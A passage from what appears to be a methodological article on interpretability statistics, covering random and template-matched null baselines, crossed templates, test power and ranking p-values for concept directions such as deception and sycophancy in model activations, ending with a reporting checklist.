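Random directions are also a weak control for experiments that remove a direction from the activations. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes by 66.3 per cent on average, more than two thousand times the median reduction for random directions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* notes that this random baseline measures dimensionality, not concept structure. In the role-play study, removing only the instruction's direction would eliminate 40 per cent of the squared distance between the class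 means. Removing a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would eliminate about 0.02 per cent, so the instruction's direction would also exceed the random baseline, by a factor of about 1,600.

### What strict controls cost

A null that preserves more of the procedure for building a direction can also preserve part of the effect under study. Telling a model to play a character and stay in that role asks it for a kind of pretence, which may be part of how the model represents deception. A comparison with the template-matched null would treat that pretence as an effect of the template. Luo and colleagues' sign-flipped directions had a similar problem, because many of them stayed close to the steering direction.

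Weak concepts also make the null too strict. If the unrelated concepts in the role-play study had effects half as long as deception's, the instruction would make up a larger share of their directions. The mean of the null would rise from 0.40 to 0.54, and the team's 0.45 would look unusually low. Comparing the lengths of the crossed directions would reveal the mismatch.

Unrelated concepts are hard to find. Danger and sadness may share an unpleasant tone with deception, and Xenos and colleagues note that differences in topic, style or length can remain even after researchers try to balance them. Choosing the concepts before computing any cosines at least prevents the team from keeping only the convenient ones.

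Using each contrast in both orientations also helps. Let u be the difference between formal and informal texts, and b the effect of sycophancy. With the instruction always on the positive side, the two versions have dot products of

u · b + |t|² and −u · b + |t|²

with the sycophancy direction. Any relation between formality and sycophancy cancels in the average, so the mean of the null reflects only the instruction. The relation still widens the spread, which makes the test stricter.

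A strict test may also miss a moderate relation. With a 5 per cent threshold, the template-matched test in the role-play study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a concept cosine of about 0.33, but would miss one of 0.2 more often than not. The team's 0.45 is therefore no evidence of a relation, but the test doesn't show that the concepts are unrelated. Crossing the templates makes the test somewhat more sensitive, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cosine of about 0.25. For steering, Luo and colleagues recommend testing directions with a known alignment before drawing a negative conclusion, and reporting the alignment at which the test detects them. A researcher comparing cosines could add a shared component of known size to the directions of two unrelated concepts and check whether the test detects it.

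A study with few comparison concepts can't produce a small p-value by ranking. The one-sentence study's cosine is 3.6 standard deviations above the template-matched mean, and a draw from a normal distribution would be that high about once in 6,000 times. But ranking the cosine against those of forty unrelated concepts can't give a p-value below 1/41, or 0.024. Comparing the forty concepts with one another gives 780 cosines, but these are far from independent because each concept appears in 39 of them.

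Drawing more random arrangements can't lower the p-value much when there are few distinct ones. *Context Is King* (2026) tested whether activations for the days of the week form a ring in an order imposed by the prompt. About 15 of 2,000 random orders fitted as well as the imposed one. A ring of seven days looks the same from any starting point and in either direction, so 14 orders are equivalent, and a few others happen to fit equally well. The p-value in this test therefore can't fall much below 0.008.

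### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. For a claim based on a concept direction, readers also need:

- the full prompts for both classes, including the template and any shared reference set;
- the layer and token position, and the data used to choose them;
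- the raw score, with the mean, spread and number of draws of each null;
- the activations' effective dimension and the directions' split-half agreement;
- the unrelated concepts, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing any scores;
- the score after crossing or removing the template;
- the score of a word classifier trained and tested on the same texts;
- the smallest relation that the test could reliably have detected.
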